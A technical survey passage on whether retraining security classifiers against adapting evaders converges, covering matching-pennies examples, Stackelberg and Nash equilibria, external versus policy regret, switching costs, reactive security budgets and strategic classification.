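# Convergence or cycling when detectors are retrained against adapting evaders

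## The contest, and what it means for it to settle

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items, such as files, emails, payments or network connections, into malicious and benign. Many classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. When attackers notice that their items are being blocked, they change them. The defender collects the changed items and retrains the classifier, and the attackers change their items again. Researchers in computer security and game theory have asked whether this process ever settles, and in whose favour.

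Each round of the contest begins when the defender deploys a detector (the word covers both the classifier and whoever runs it). Evaders then look for ways to alter malicious items so that the detector passes them as benign. Victims' complaints or analysts' reviews later reveal some of the missed items, which are then labelled malicious. The defender fits a new detector to data that include these labelled misses and deploys it, which starts the next round. The evasion rate is the share of malicious items that the current detector misses.

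Most of the difficulty is in labelling and retraining. The defender never learns of misses that nobody reports, and learns of the rest only after a delay, during which the old detector stays in use. The defender also has to choose whether to retrain on only the most recent evasive samples (latest-only retraining) or on every evasive sample so far (cumulative retraining).

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, described this loop as a "reactive" arms race. The evader studies the detector and devises an attack; the designer studies the attack and responds, typically by retraining on the new samples or by adding features that detect them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give an example from spam filtering. A spammer finds that the word "cheap" counts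 against a message and writes "che4p" instead, and the retrained filter learns "che4p" as a spam word. The paper describes the cycle as continuing "in perpetuity", which summarizes how such races had gone and is not a theorem.

Both works recommend a "proactive" arms race instead, in which the designer plays both parts before deployment, repeatedly guessing the likely attacks, simulating them, measuring the damage and building countermeasures. Evaders then need more time and skill to find a weakness, which delays each step of the reactive race, but nothing in the scheme makes the race end. A defender who only reacts cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before, so Biggio and Roli (2017) favour the proactive race in *Wild Patterns*. However, a simulation covers only the attacks that the designer thought of. Laboratory contests between detectors and evaders are mostly proactive races,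 since one team runs both sides.

### Two traits, one check

A small example shows why the contest might not settle. Suppose every malicious item has two telltale traits, A and B. The detector can check only one of them, and the evader can disguise only one. The detector misses an item when the evader has disguised the trait it checks.

| | Evader disguises A | Evader disguises B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector checks A | missed (1) | caught (0) |
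| Detector checks B | caught (0) | missed (1) |

The numbers are evasion rates, which the evader tries to raise and the detector is trained to lower. A best response is the choice that does best against the other side's current choice. If the detector checks A, the evader's best response is to disguise A. The detector's best response is then to check B, the evader responds by disguising B, the detector returns to checking A, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, and no cell of the table meets that condition.

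Game theorists call this game matching pennies. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less abstract version, in which a defender has one sensor and two routes to guard. The attacker takes the unguarded route, the defender moves the sensor there, and the attacker switches to the other route. The sensor is already perfect, so a better one would not help.

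An equilibrium appears once both sides may randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. Let the detector check A with probability $p$ and the evader disguise A with probability $q$. Disguising A gets an item through with probability $p$, and disguising B with probability $1-p$. An evader who knows $p$ can always get the larger of the two, which is at least one half and equals one half only at $p = 1/2$, so the detector does best to set $p = 1/2$. Likewise, checking A misses a share $q$ of items and checking B misses $1-q$. A detector that knows $q$ can always get the smaller of these, which is at most one half, so the evader does best to set $q = 1/2$. At the equilibrium, each side therefore chooses A or B with equal probability, and the detector misses half the items. This miss rate is the value of the game, because each side can guarantee itself a result at least this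 good whatever the other does.

The guarantee holds only if the evader cannot see the result of the detector's coin flip before moving. If the detector's choice is fixed and the evader can discover it first, the evader disguises that trait and the detector misses every item. Lin and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the two-trait game, the evasion rate is one half when both sides move without seeing the other's choice, one when the evader sees the detector's actual configuration, and one half when the evader knows the odds but not the draw.

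Conitzer (2016) adds in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that randomising over a choice gains nothing if the opponent then sees the choice. This is a problem for defenders who retrain on a schedule. If a defender tosses a coin on the first of each month to decide which detector to deploy, evaders who can send test items and watch the results will soon learn which trait to disguise, and the coin toss will not help for the rest of the month. To hold the evasion rate at one half, the defender has to toss the coin again for each item.

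When one side commits first, knowing that the other will see the commitment and respond optimally, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Deploying a detector closely resembles such a commitment, but a defender who simply retrains on last month's misses isn't playing a Stackelberg strategy, because they are choosing a best response to past evasions without considering how evaders will respond.

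The two-trait game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Conitzer explains that a zero-sum game always has a value, and that committing to odds in such a game is worth exactly as much as moving simultaneously. This equivalence fails in general-sum games, where gains and losses need not cancel. Conitzer gives a two-by-two game in which the first player earns 1 when both move at once, 2 by committing to a fixed action, and nearly 2.5 by committing to odds.

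Real detection problems are mostly general-sum, if only because false alarms hurt the defender and not the evader. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) simulates a contest between detectors and social media accounts that run state influence campaigns. In the version where the accounts only try to evade, the detector loses two points for a miss and the evader gains one, and only the detector is penalized for slow decisions. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), the equilibrium that suits such a game depends on whether the defender can commit to a strategy. The choice of equilibrium sometimes makes no difference. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in one class of security games, any strategy that is best to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

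For zero-sum games there is a standard measure of distance from equilibrium, the duality gap: the total that both sides could gain by switching to best responses. In the two-trait game it is

$$\max(p,\,1-p) - \min(q,\,1-q),$$

which is zero when both sides toss fair coins and positive otherwise. Suppose the detector always checks A while the evader tosses a fair coin. The evasion rate is one half, exactly the value of the game, yet the gap is also one half, because the evader could get everything through by always disguising A. A defender who watched only the evasion rate would see nothing wrong.

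### Five meanings of "converges"

Authors who write that a contest of this kind converges may have any of these in mind:

- The deployed detector stops changing. Theorists call the strategy in use in the final round the last iterate, and usually ask whether its duality gap goes to zero. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, note that this is a little weaker than it sounds, since a vanishing gap does not by itself bring play to a single equilibrium when a game has several.
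- The average over rounds settles. The share of rounds in which the detector checked A can approach a limit even if the detector switches every time.
- Regret per round vanishes. Regret is, roughly, how many more items the detector missed than the best single fixed detector would have missed on the same recorded attacks.
- Evaders find no new evasions.
- The evasion rate levels off, at zero or anywhere else.

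These criteria can disagree even in the two-trait game. Suppose the evader sees each new detector, and the defender retrains only on the latest misses. The detector then alternates endlessly between checking A and checking B, and misses every attack. Its average strategy still approaches half A and half B, which is the equilibrium strategy, and so does the evader's. Regret does not vanish, because a detector that always checked A would have missed only half of the same attacks. The evader has a working disguise in every round, but from the third round on it is always one it has used before. The evasion rate is constant at 100 per cent. The contest therefore counts as settled by its average strategies and its evasion rate, even though the detector catches nothing.

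The averages look so good because the two sides' regrets cancel. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that the duality gap of the averaged strategies equals the sum of the two regrets divided by the number of rounds. Here the detector's regret is half an item per round, and the evader's is minus half an item per round because the evader did better than any fixed disguise would have, so the gap is zero.

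An average is useful to a defender who can deploy it by keeping old detectors and drawing one at random. Tian and Rizoiu take this approach, and the outcome of each of their contests is an even mixture of each side's last few versions, with one version drawn per account. A defender who deploys only the newest detector exposes the last iterate to the evaders. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that theorists have gradually shifted their attention from averages to last iterates, partly to meet the needs of applications.

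Vanishing regret doesn't guarantee convergence either. Nguyen and colleagues study a variant of regret matching, a learning rule that shifts weight towards the actions that would have done better so far. Its regret per round vanishes whatever the other side does. In one explicit game, play converges to a single Nash equilibrium when the two players update in turn, but when they update simultaneously from the same start, the duality gap stays bounded away from zero. Even where last iterates do converge, they may take a long time. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) reports that, for one leading no-regret method, no last-iterate guarantee holds uniformly across games.

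Experimenters rarely compute regret or a duality gap, and usually count evasions instead. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested an automated tool that alters malware files against a detector with cumulative retraining, and planned to stop when the tool found no new evasions. They tracked whether the evasion rate had become stable and called the end state an approximate Nash equilibrium. For the malware family Strab, the tool found 128 new evasions in the first round, then 118, 25, 99 and 1. Stopping after the third round because the count was falling would have missed the 99 found in the fourth. For another family, DCRat, the count stayed at 155 for three successive rounds before it collapsed.

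The Strab contest ended at an evasion rate of 1.89 per cent on test files, after two earlier rates of 77.36 and 45.28 per cent for the same family. With 53 test files, these rates would correspond to 1, 41 and 24 misses respectively, so the final plateau may well represent a single file.

A finding of "no new evasions" also depends on how hard someone searched. *REPLICANT* (2026) presents a program that learns to evade malware detectors. With a fixed training budget, the program found fewer evasions as a detector hardened over the rounds, so its designers raised the budget. Tian and Rizoiu ran a more direct check. They let contests run until the miss rate was stable or a cap on rounds was reached, froze the resulting detectors, and trained fresh evaders against them. One detector's miss rate rose from 19 to 31 per cent when the fresh evader started from the same behaviour as the evaders in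 the detector's training, and from 33 to 64 per cent when it started from a different one. Their best detector, which had trained against a whole population of evaders, had a much smaller rise, from 15 to 23 per cent in the worst case. At a Nash equilibrium a fresh evader would gain nothing, so this kind of re-attack is probably the best practical substitute for a duality gap.

### Four kinds of evidence

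A proof covers every contest that meets its assumptions, and a single counterexample can disprove a general claim, as the two-route network does for the claim that fixed choices always settle. The proofs are weakest in their assumptions, because most of the theorems assume a fixed list of moves with fixed payoffs, and a real evader may come up with a trait C that isn't on the list.

In laboratory contests, the evaders react to the detector under test, and the experimenter can rerun the rounds with one thing changed. The evader limits what these contests can establish, because it is usually one program with one set of alterations. The labels also tend to be instant and complete, which they never are for a defender in operation.

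A replay takes a dated archive of real items and retrains a detector on it at chosen intervals, with labels arriving after a chosen delay. If the makers of those items were reacting to any detectors, it was to the ones in use at the time. Tian and Rizoiu show that accuracy can fall in such data even when no operator is trying to avoid detection. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 (where 1 is perfect) on campaigns by the state actor they had trained on, but 0.52 to 0.55 on another actor's campaigns. Replays can therefore measure fairly well how much accuracy is lost to stale training data, but they provide little evidence of how evaders would respond to a different retraining schedule.

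Reports from systems in operation involve real evaders and a real defender, but almost never a control group. Image spam is the standard example. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders extracted the text with character recognition and blocked known pictures by signature. Spammers added random noise to defeat both methods, and researchers then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined. Biggio and colleagues call the cause "debatable" because, although the classifiers may have helped, pictures also took spammers longer to make and more bandwidth to send than text.

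## Regret guarantees against evaders who ignore or react to the detector

The most general proofs about this contest require almost no assumptions about how evaders choose their attacks. They come from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies repeated decisions made with feedback from earlier ones. Suppose a defender has $N$ candidate detectors and deploys one in each of $T$ rounds. Candidate $i$'s loss in round $t$, written $\ell_t(i)$, is its evasion rate on that round's attacks, whether or not it was deployed. A defender who stores the attacks can run them through every candidate afterwards and learn all $N$ losses, which is called full feedback.

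A fixed list of candidates can cover retraining, because a candidate can be a retraining rule instead of a finished detector. For example, latest-only retraining could be one candidate and cumulative retraining another. Each rule's loss in a round is then the loss of the detector it would have produced for that round.

### Exponential weights

Deploying the candidate with the smallest total loss so far can fail badly. Kandasamy's *Introduction to Online Learning* gives a sequence of losses in which the leading candidate changes every round and the defender misses almost everything, as with latest-only retraining in the two-trait game. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an opponent who knows the rule can work out its next choice and make that choice fail (Li, Yang and Zhou, *Online Learning*, 2018).

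The standard remedy is to choose at random, with odds that favour candidates with a good record. The exponential-weights algorithm (also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights) deploys candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the candidate's total loss before round $t$ and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Its expected regret on the recorded attacks, which theorists call external regret, is at most

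$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \quad\text{which equals}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N} \quad\text{when}\quad \eta = \sqrt{8\ln N / T}.$$

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}$, which starts at $N$. At the end this sum is at least as large as the weight of the best candidate alone, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that candidate's total loss. On the other hand, whenever the defender expects to lose a lot in a round, much of the weight must sit on candidates that are about to lose it. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) makes this exact: in each round $\ln W$ changes by at most $-\eta$ times the defender's expected loss, plus $\eta^2/8$. If $L_D$ is the defender's total expected loss, then

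$$-\eta L^* - \ln N \;\le\; \ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \;\le\; -\eta L_D + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8},$$

and rearranging gives the bound on $L_D - L^*$.

With ten candidates and a fresh draw every day for a year, the learning rate is about 0.22, so a candidate that is ten full days of misses behind the leader gets about a tenth of the leader's probability. The regret bound is 20.5, so the average evasion rate over the year is at most 5.6 percentage points above that of the best single candidate. With a thousand candidates, the excess is still at most 9.7 points. The number of rounds matters much more. With ten candidates and one draw a month, the bound for a year is 31 points, which is a very weak guarantee.

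Setting $\eta$ this way requires knowing $T$ in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) gives a short proof that a rate shrinking as $\sqrt{4\ln N/t}$ keeps the regret below $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$, or below 29 in the daily example. Li and colleagues report a matching lower bound for losses of this kind, which leaves little room for improvement.

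### When attacks depend on past detectors

An oblivious adversary's moves do not depend on what the learner does. Against such an evader, the best single candidate would have faced the same recorded attacks, so the bound means that the defender came within 5.6 points of how that candidate would have done. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor too small to move the market. A small firm that builds its own spam filter is probably in a similar position, because spammers have little reason to tune their messages against it.

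An adaptive adversary chooses its moves based on the learner's past choices. The inequality still holds against such an adversary, because the proof above only requires evaders to choose a round's attacks before they see that round's draw. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, consider this property of multiplicative weights crucial for applications to games. But the comparison changes meaning, because the deployed detectors provoked the recorded attacks, and a defender who had used candidate 3 all year would have received different ones.

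Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that when evaders react to the detector, external regret compares the defender with an impossible situation, in which evaders respond to one series of detectors while the defender runs another. External regret can also make a bad detector look good. If a detector provokes attacks that get past every candidate, a defender can deploy it forever with almost no external regret, because every alternative does equally badly on those attacks.

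Their replacement is policy regret. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ of a defender who has deployed $x_1,\dots,x_t$. The two quantities are

$$\text{external regret} = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y),$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y),$$

with expected values where the defender randomises. The second formula gives the fixed detector $y$ the attacks that $y$ itself would have provoked. Against an oblivious evader the two coincide.

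External regret and policy regret can differ by $T-1$ in the two-trait game. Suppose the evader disguises nothing in round 1 and then, in each later round, disguises whichever trait the detector checked in the round before. A defender who always checks A misses every attack from round 2 on, for a total loss of $T-1$. Always checking B would have caught every one of the recorded attacks, so the external regret is $T-1$. But if the defender had really always checked B, the evader would have disguised B from round 2 on and the loss would again have been $T-1$, so the policy regret is zero.

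Zero policy regret means little here, because both fixed detectors fail in almost every round. A defender who alternates between A and B catches everything. Even exponential weights does far better than a fixed choice. One of the two traits was disguised in at most half the rounds, so the external-regret bound caps the defender's expected loss at about $T/2$ plus a term of order $\sqrt T$. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, use the same payoffs to argue for comparing the learner with every sequence of actions instead of only the constant ones. (They say the fixed choice also has zero external regret, but by their definition it is $T-1$.) This stricter standard is often unattainable. If the right detector in each round depends on a coin toss, some sequence of detectors is perfect in hindsight, but no learner can find it in advance.

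Now suppose evaders study only the first detector deployed. If it checks A, they build a tool that disguises both traits and use it from round 2 on. If it checks B, they give up on disguises. A defender who starts with A misses everything after round 1, whatever they deploy later. The external regret is zero, since both candidates have the same loss in every round. The policy regret is $T-1$, because a defender who had used B throughout would have missed nothing.

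### Evaders who never forget

Arora and colleagues generalize this second case by proving that, for every learning rule, there is an adaptive adversary against which policy regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the proof, $y$ is any detector that the rule might deploy first, and $p$ is the probability that it does. The evader defeats all candidates from round 2 on if the first detector was $y$, and none of them otherwise. The defender's expected loss is therefore $p(T-1)$, while any fixed detector other than $y$ would have zero loss. Exponential weights starts with equal odds, so with ten candidates $p$ is 0.1, and the expected policy regret after a year of daily rounds is 36.4. It increases by 0.1 every day after that, whichever detectors the defender deploys later.

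The theorem constructs a separate evader for each rule, so it leaves open whether some rule does well against the evaders that a particular defender actually meets. It is also rather contrived that a single unlucky opening ruins the defender. The paper's second example doesn't depend on such an opening. It uses EXP3, a version of exponential weights for defenders who learn only the loss of the detector they deployed (bandit feedback). EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that detector, which makes its loss estimates correct on average. An evader who reproduces EXP3's calculations can set each detector's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. The probabilities then even out and the defender's loss grows linearly, whereas the total loss of any one detector, used throughout, would have grown more slowly than $T$.

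### Evaders who remember m rounds

Policy regret becomes manageable if the evader's memory is limited. An adversary is $m$-memory-bounded if its effect on the loss in round $t$ depends only on the current detector and the previous $m$ detectors. An oblivious adversary has $m=0$, and the evader who copies last round's check has $m=1$.

For these evaders, Arora and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret. The defender divides the rounds into batches of length $\tau$, longer than $m$, and keeps one detector throughout each batch. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives the average loss as if it came from a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the evader no longer remembers any earlier detector and behaves as if the current one had always been there. The average loss therefore approximates the loss that detector would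 have if the defender kept it permanently.

If the original algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the slowed version has policy regret of at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by the batch length. The second adds one full loss for each of the $m$ contaminated rounds at the start of every batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, as it is for EXP3, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In general, batching turns regret of order $T^q$ into policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

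This works with bandit feedback. Stored attacks would be of limited help, because the items that arrive during a batch are responses to the detector in use. Replaying them through another candidate does not show what evaders would have sent after facing that candidate for a batch.

A regret bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$ takes many more rounds to become useful. For EXP3 with $N$ candidates, the leading term of the bound is $(m+1)(7N\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With ten candidates, $m=1$ and 365 rounds, this is 556, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Getting within 10 percentage points of the best fixed detector would take about 1.3 million rounds, in batches of 20. Exponential weights reaches 10 points of external regret after 116 rounds. Both figures are worst cases, and the constants in the first are probably loose, but a defender who deploys a few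 dozen detectors a year can't get a useful policy-regret guarantee this way.

The defender also can't get around this by drawing detectors more often. If evaders remember a month of detectors, $m$ is 30 with daily draws and about 720 with hourly draws. The number of rounds rises by the same factor, and because the bound is proportional to $m+1$, the guarantee per round gets worse.

A regret guarantee also means little if the best fixed detector performs poorly. In the two-trait game, every fixed choice fails against an evader who copies last round's check, so the list of candidates has to include detectors that randomize for each item. The benchmark then resembles the best commitment in a Stackelberg game. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) makes this connection explicit.

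### The cost of switching

Arora and colleagues left open whether the $T^{2/3}$ rate is just an artefact of batching. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) settled this for bandit feedback, using a seemingly very mild opponent: an oblivious adversary plus a penalty of 1 whenever the learner changes its action. This is a special case of an adversary with a memory of one round. Defenders do face such penalties, since each new detector needs testing and may bring a burst of false alarms.

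In the proof, one candidate detector is better than the rest by a small margin $\epsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the losses of all candidates rise and fall together at random, as they might if waves of attacks raised every detector's miss rate at once. A defender who stays with one detector therefore learns nothing about which candidate is better. Detecting so small a margin takes about $1/\epsilon^2$, or $T^{2/3}$, switches between candidates. The defender loses about $T^{2/3}$ either way, because making those switches incurs that much in charges and not making them loses $\epsilon$ in each of the $T$ rounds.

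Most of the technical work went into designing the random pattern. A defender could average away independent noise while barely switching. A plain random walk, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had used earlier in 2013, drifts outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues avoided both problems by building a walk that takes steps on many time scales. Their argument also yields a trade-off that holds even when switching is not penalized: an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ under bandit feedback can be forced to switch in nearly a constant fraction of rounds.

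With full feedback, switching charges no longer worsen the regret rate, which returns to $\sqrt T$. But full feedback does not help against every evader with memory. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for an adversary who remembers a single round. In their construction, the loss in each round depends on the previous round's choice and includes a switching charge. The defender sees the losses of all candidate detectors, but they all depend on the detector used in the previous round, so the losses of the unused candidates add no information.

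The table shows the worst-case growth of policy regret, omitting logarithmic factors. It follows the survey of known rates by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, updated where the two later papers closed gaps.

| Evader | Defender sees every candidate's loss | Defender sees only the deployed detector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge per switch | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
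| Remembers a fixed number of rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

Claims in the older literature that EXP3 achieves $\sqrt T$ regret against adaptive adversaries are correct, but they concern external regret.

### Can a defender have both?

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, even though policy regret looks like the stricter test. In a detection version of the paper's counterexample, after two rounds of detector A, a third round of A catches half the attacks, while a switch to detector B catches all of them. In every other situation, all attacks get through.

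Always using A catches half the attacks, the most any strategy can catch in the long run. But B would have caught all the recorded attacks, so the external regret is about $T/2$. The repeating sequence A, A, B has no external regret, because it switches exactly when switching helps, but it catches only a third of the attacks, so its policy regret is about $T/6$. The paper proves that every sequence with low regret by one measure has high regret by the other.

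The paper's second result concerns opponents who, unlike this one, are trying to win. If both players use no-regret algorithms that are stable as well, meaning that a change in the last $m$ observations moves their choices only a little, both also get sublinear policy regret. Exponential weights and EXP3 meet both conditions. The guarantee is limited because it uses a modified definition of policy regret, in which the comparison replaces only the last $m$ detectors, not the whole history. An evader who learns slowly will hardly react to $m$ rounds of a new detector but may well adapt completely over a year, and the modified measure leaves that adaptation out. The discussion of gradual updates covers what such play converges to.

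Low policy regret also narrows down the outcome of a contest less than low external regret does. When both players' external regret vanishes, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which neither side would gain by switching to one fixed action if the other carried on as before. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a policy equilibrium by letting the other side react to the switch, and prove that play with no policy regret converges to the set of these equilibria. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria have no coarse correlated counterpart because they hold only when each side expects a deviation to provoke a response.

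Later work has mostly looked for assumptions about evaders that make learning faster. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study Markov games, in which each round consists of several moves and the situation changes between them. Limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough in these games. Even an opponent with no memory can make the learner need exponentially many rounds if its behaviour varies arbitrarily over time, and one that follows a fixed response rule is still hard to learn about when the learner has very many strategies. They recover a $\sqrt T$ rate by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies. Evaders may not satisfy this assumption. In the two-trait game, an optimal evader switches entirely from disguising B to disguising A as the probability of checking A crosses one half.

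### How much do evaders remember?

The kind of attack determines which row of the table applies, and none of these papers estimates $m$ from attack data. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) comes closest to a realistic case, with a hospital that audits temporary staff who might snoop in patient records. Each employee adapts to the audits for a while and then leaves, and the successor starts afresh. The paper therefore models an adversary who forgets everything every $k$ rounds. It rejects the more obvious model, an adversary who recalls the last $k$ outcomes, because such an adversary can use their own actions as reminders and so carry information forward indefinitely.

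Fraud most closely resembles the hospital case. Crews lose their stolen cards and accounts and are replaced by others, so a memory that resets is a fair approximation, at least where crews do not sell each other their methods. But feedback is poor because the defender may never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, which brings the defender's situation closer to the right-hand column.

For spam, a short memory seems reasonable because a spammer needs to get a message past today's filter, and last year's filter has little bearing on that. Malik and colleagues assume that the loss of each action depends on how often the learner used it in the last $m$ rounds, which may fit even better. This would happen if evaders got better at beating a filter through exposure and lost that skill when it was withdrawn. If the relationship stays the same over time, a learner can keep its regret against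 the best possible rotation of actions to order $\sqrt T$.

Malware is the hardest case for these theorems because its authors build new versions from old code, and a disguise that once defeated a detector can stay in the code for years. This is the problem of reminders that Blocki and colleagues identified, and it makes any fixed memory bound $m$ doubtful. Slow reactions don't imply a limited memory, since an evader can take a month to respond and still never forget what worked before, although *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) does treat an adversary's reaction delay as a limit on its effective memory.

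*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the evader unlimited memory but limits the total size of its reactions over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T$. Old disguises that each shift the miss rate slightly might stay within that limit, but evaders who rework their files after every update would exceed it, because their reactions add up in proportion to $T$.

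## Regret guarantees built for defenders

The theorems on policy regret are pessimistic because they allow evaders to react in any way. Results based on a model of the defender's own problem can give stronger guarantees because they assume more. Some even imply that the contest between defender and evaders converges.

### Moving a budget towards past attacks

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, asked whether a defender who only responds to attacks can do as well as one who studies the system in advance. They model the system as a graph in which each node is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting node, and it earns the rewards attached to the nodes along the way. The defender divides a budget $B$ among the edges, which can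 make attacks more expensive but never impossible. If edge $e$ receives $d(e)$, using it costs the attacker $d(e)/w(e)$, where $w(e)$ is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard that step is to defend.

The reactive defender knows nothing about the graph at first and discovers an edge only when an attack uses it. The attacker sees the current division of the budget before choosing a path. After $t$ attacks, the defender sets

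$$d_{t+1}(e) = B\,\frac{\beta_t^{-n_t(e)/w(e)}}{\sum_{e'} \beta_t^{-n_t(e')/w(e')}},$$

where $n_t(e)$ is the number of attacks so far that used edge $e$, and the sum covers the edges seen so far. This is exponential weights with money in place of probability. The parameter $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 over time, so each new attack moves less of the budget than the one before.

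The paper measures the attacker's return on attack, which is total rewards divided by total costs. Its main theorem bounds the competitive ratio: for any $\alpha > 0$, the return against the reactive defender is at most $1+\alpha$ times the return against the best fixed division of the budget, provided that

$$T \ge \left(\tfrac{13}{\sqrt2}\,(1+\tfrac1\alpha)\,W\right)^2 \ln|E|,$$

where $W$ is the total attack surface of the edges leaving the starting node and $|E|$ is the number of edges. The paper's introduction puts the required number of rounds at order $1/\alpha$, but the theorem and a matching lower bound both need the square.

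Overreacting fails, for example, when two parallel edges lead to one target, each edge has attack surface 1, and the defender has a budget of 1. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the edge just attacked, the attacker sees this and uses the other edge at no cost every time. Latest-only retraining fails the same way in the two-trait game. Under the update rule, the attacker gets two free attacks, which reveal the edges to the defender. An attacker who then always takes the less defended edge still alternates, but the numbers of attacks on the two edges never differ by more than one. The budget therefore stays close to an even split, and each attack costs nearly half a unit. No fixed division of the budget can guarantee more than half a unit per attack.

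The theorem's constants are very loose, so it requires about 28,000 rounds for a ratio of 1.1 on this tiny graph. The paper also bounds the attacker's average profit, and applying that bound directly gives a ratio of about 1.08 after 365 rounds.

The theorem compares the two defences on the same recorded attacks, so it bounds external regret. That matters less here than usual because the comparison includes the fixed division that holds up best against an attacker who adapts to it. The reactive defender therefore keeps the return within a factor of $1+\alpha$ of the best that any fixed division could guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who would have given up when faced with some other defence.

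A reactive defender can also do better than a proactive one. Suppose one of ten identical-looking edges leads to all the reward. A proactive defender who can't tell which edge it is has to spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return that a well-informed defence would allow. A reactive defender learns which edge to protect by watching where attacks go.

Barth and colleagues state that these results require two conditions: no single attack can be catastrophic, and the defender must be able to move budget without penalty. The model also assumes that the defender reconstructs the full path of every attack. The paper ends by advising defenders to discount old attacks exponentially, which is odd because the rule it analyses counts every past attack equally. Most importantly for this report, nothing in the model ever blocks an attack, whereas a detector either passes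 an item or blocks it.

### Senders who adapt to the current detector

Online strategic classification covers detectors that either pass or block an item. Each round now consists of a single item. The defender announces a detector $h_t$, and a sender whose item has the original form $u_t$ alters it, within limits, if that will get it passed. The defender sees only the altered form and then learns the true label $y_t$. A manipulation graph describes the limits. Its nodes are the possible forms of an item, and an edge joins two forms if a sender can turn one into the other. The largest number of edges at any node, $\Delta$, is the largest number of alternative forms available to any sender. Benign senders alter their items too, as companies do when their newsletters land in spam folders.

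The usual measure of success is Stackelberg regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(h_t, \mathrm{BR}_{h_t}(u_t), y_t\big) - \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(h, \mathrm{BR}_{h}(u_t), y_t\big),$$

where $H$ is the set of candidate detectors, $\mathrm{BR}_h(u)$ is the form that a sender with item $u$ submits when facing detector $h$, and $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second sum gives each candidate the same senders but lets them respond to that candidate. Stackelberg regret is therefore policy regret for senders who look only at today's detector.

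Suppose one candidate is perfect, meaning it makes no mistakes once senders have responded to it. If nobody could alter items, the defender could use the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the surviving candidates and, when the majority is wrong, discards every candidate that voted with it. Each mistake removes at least half of the survivors, so a defender who starts with a thousand candidates makes at most nine mistakes.

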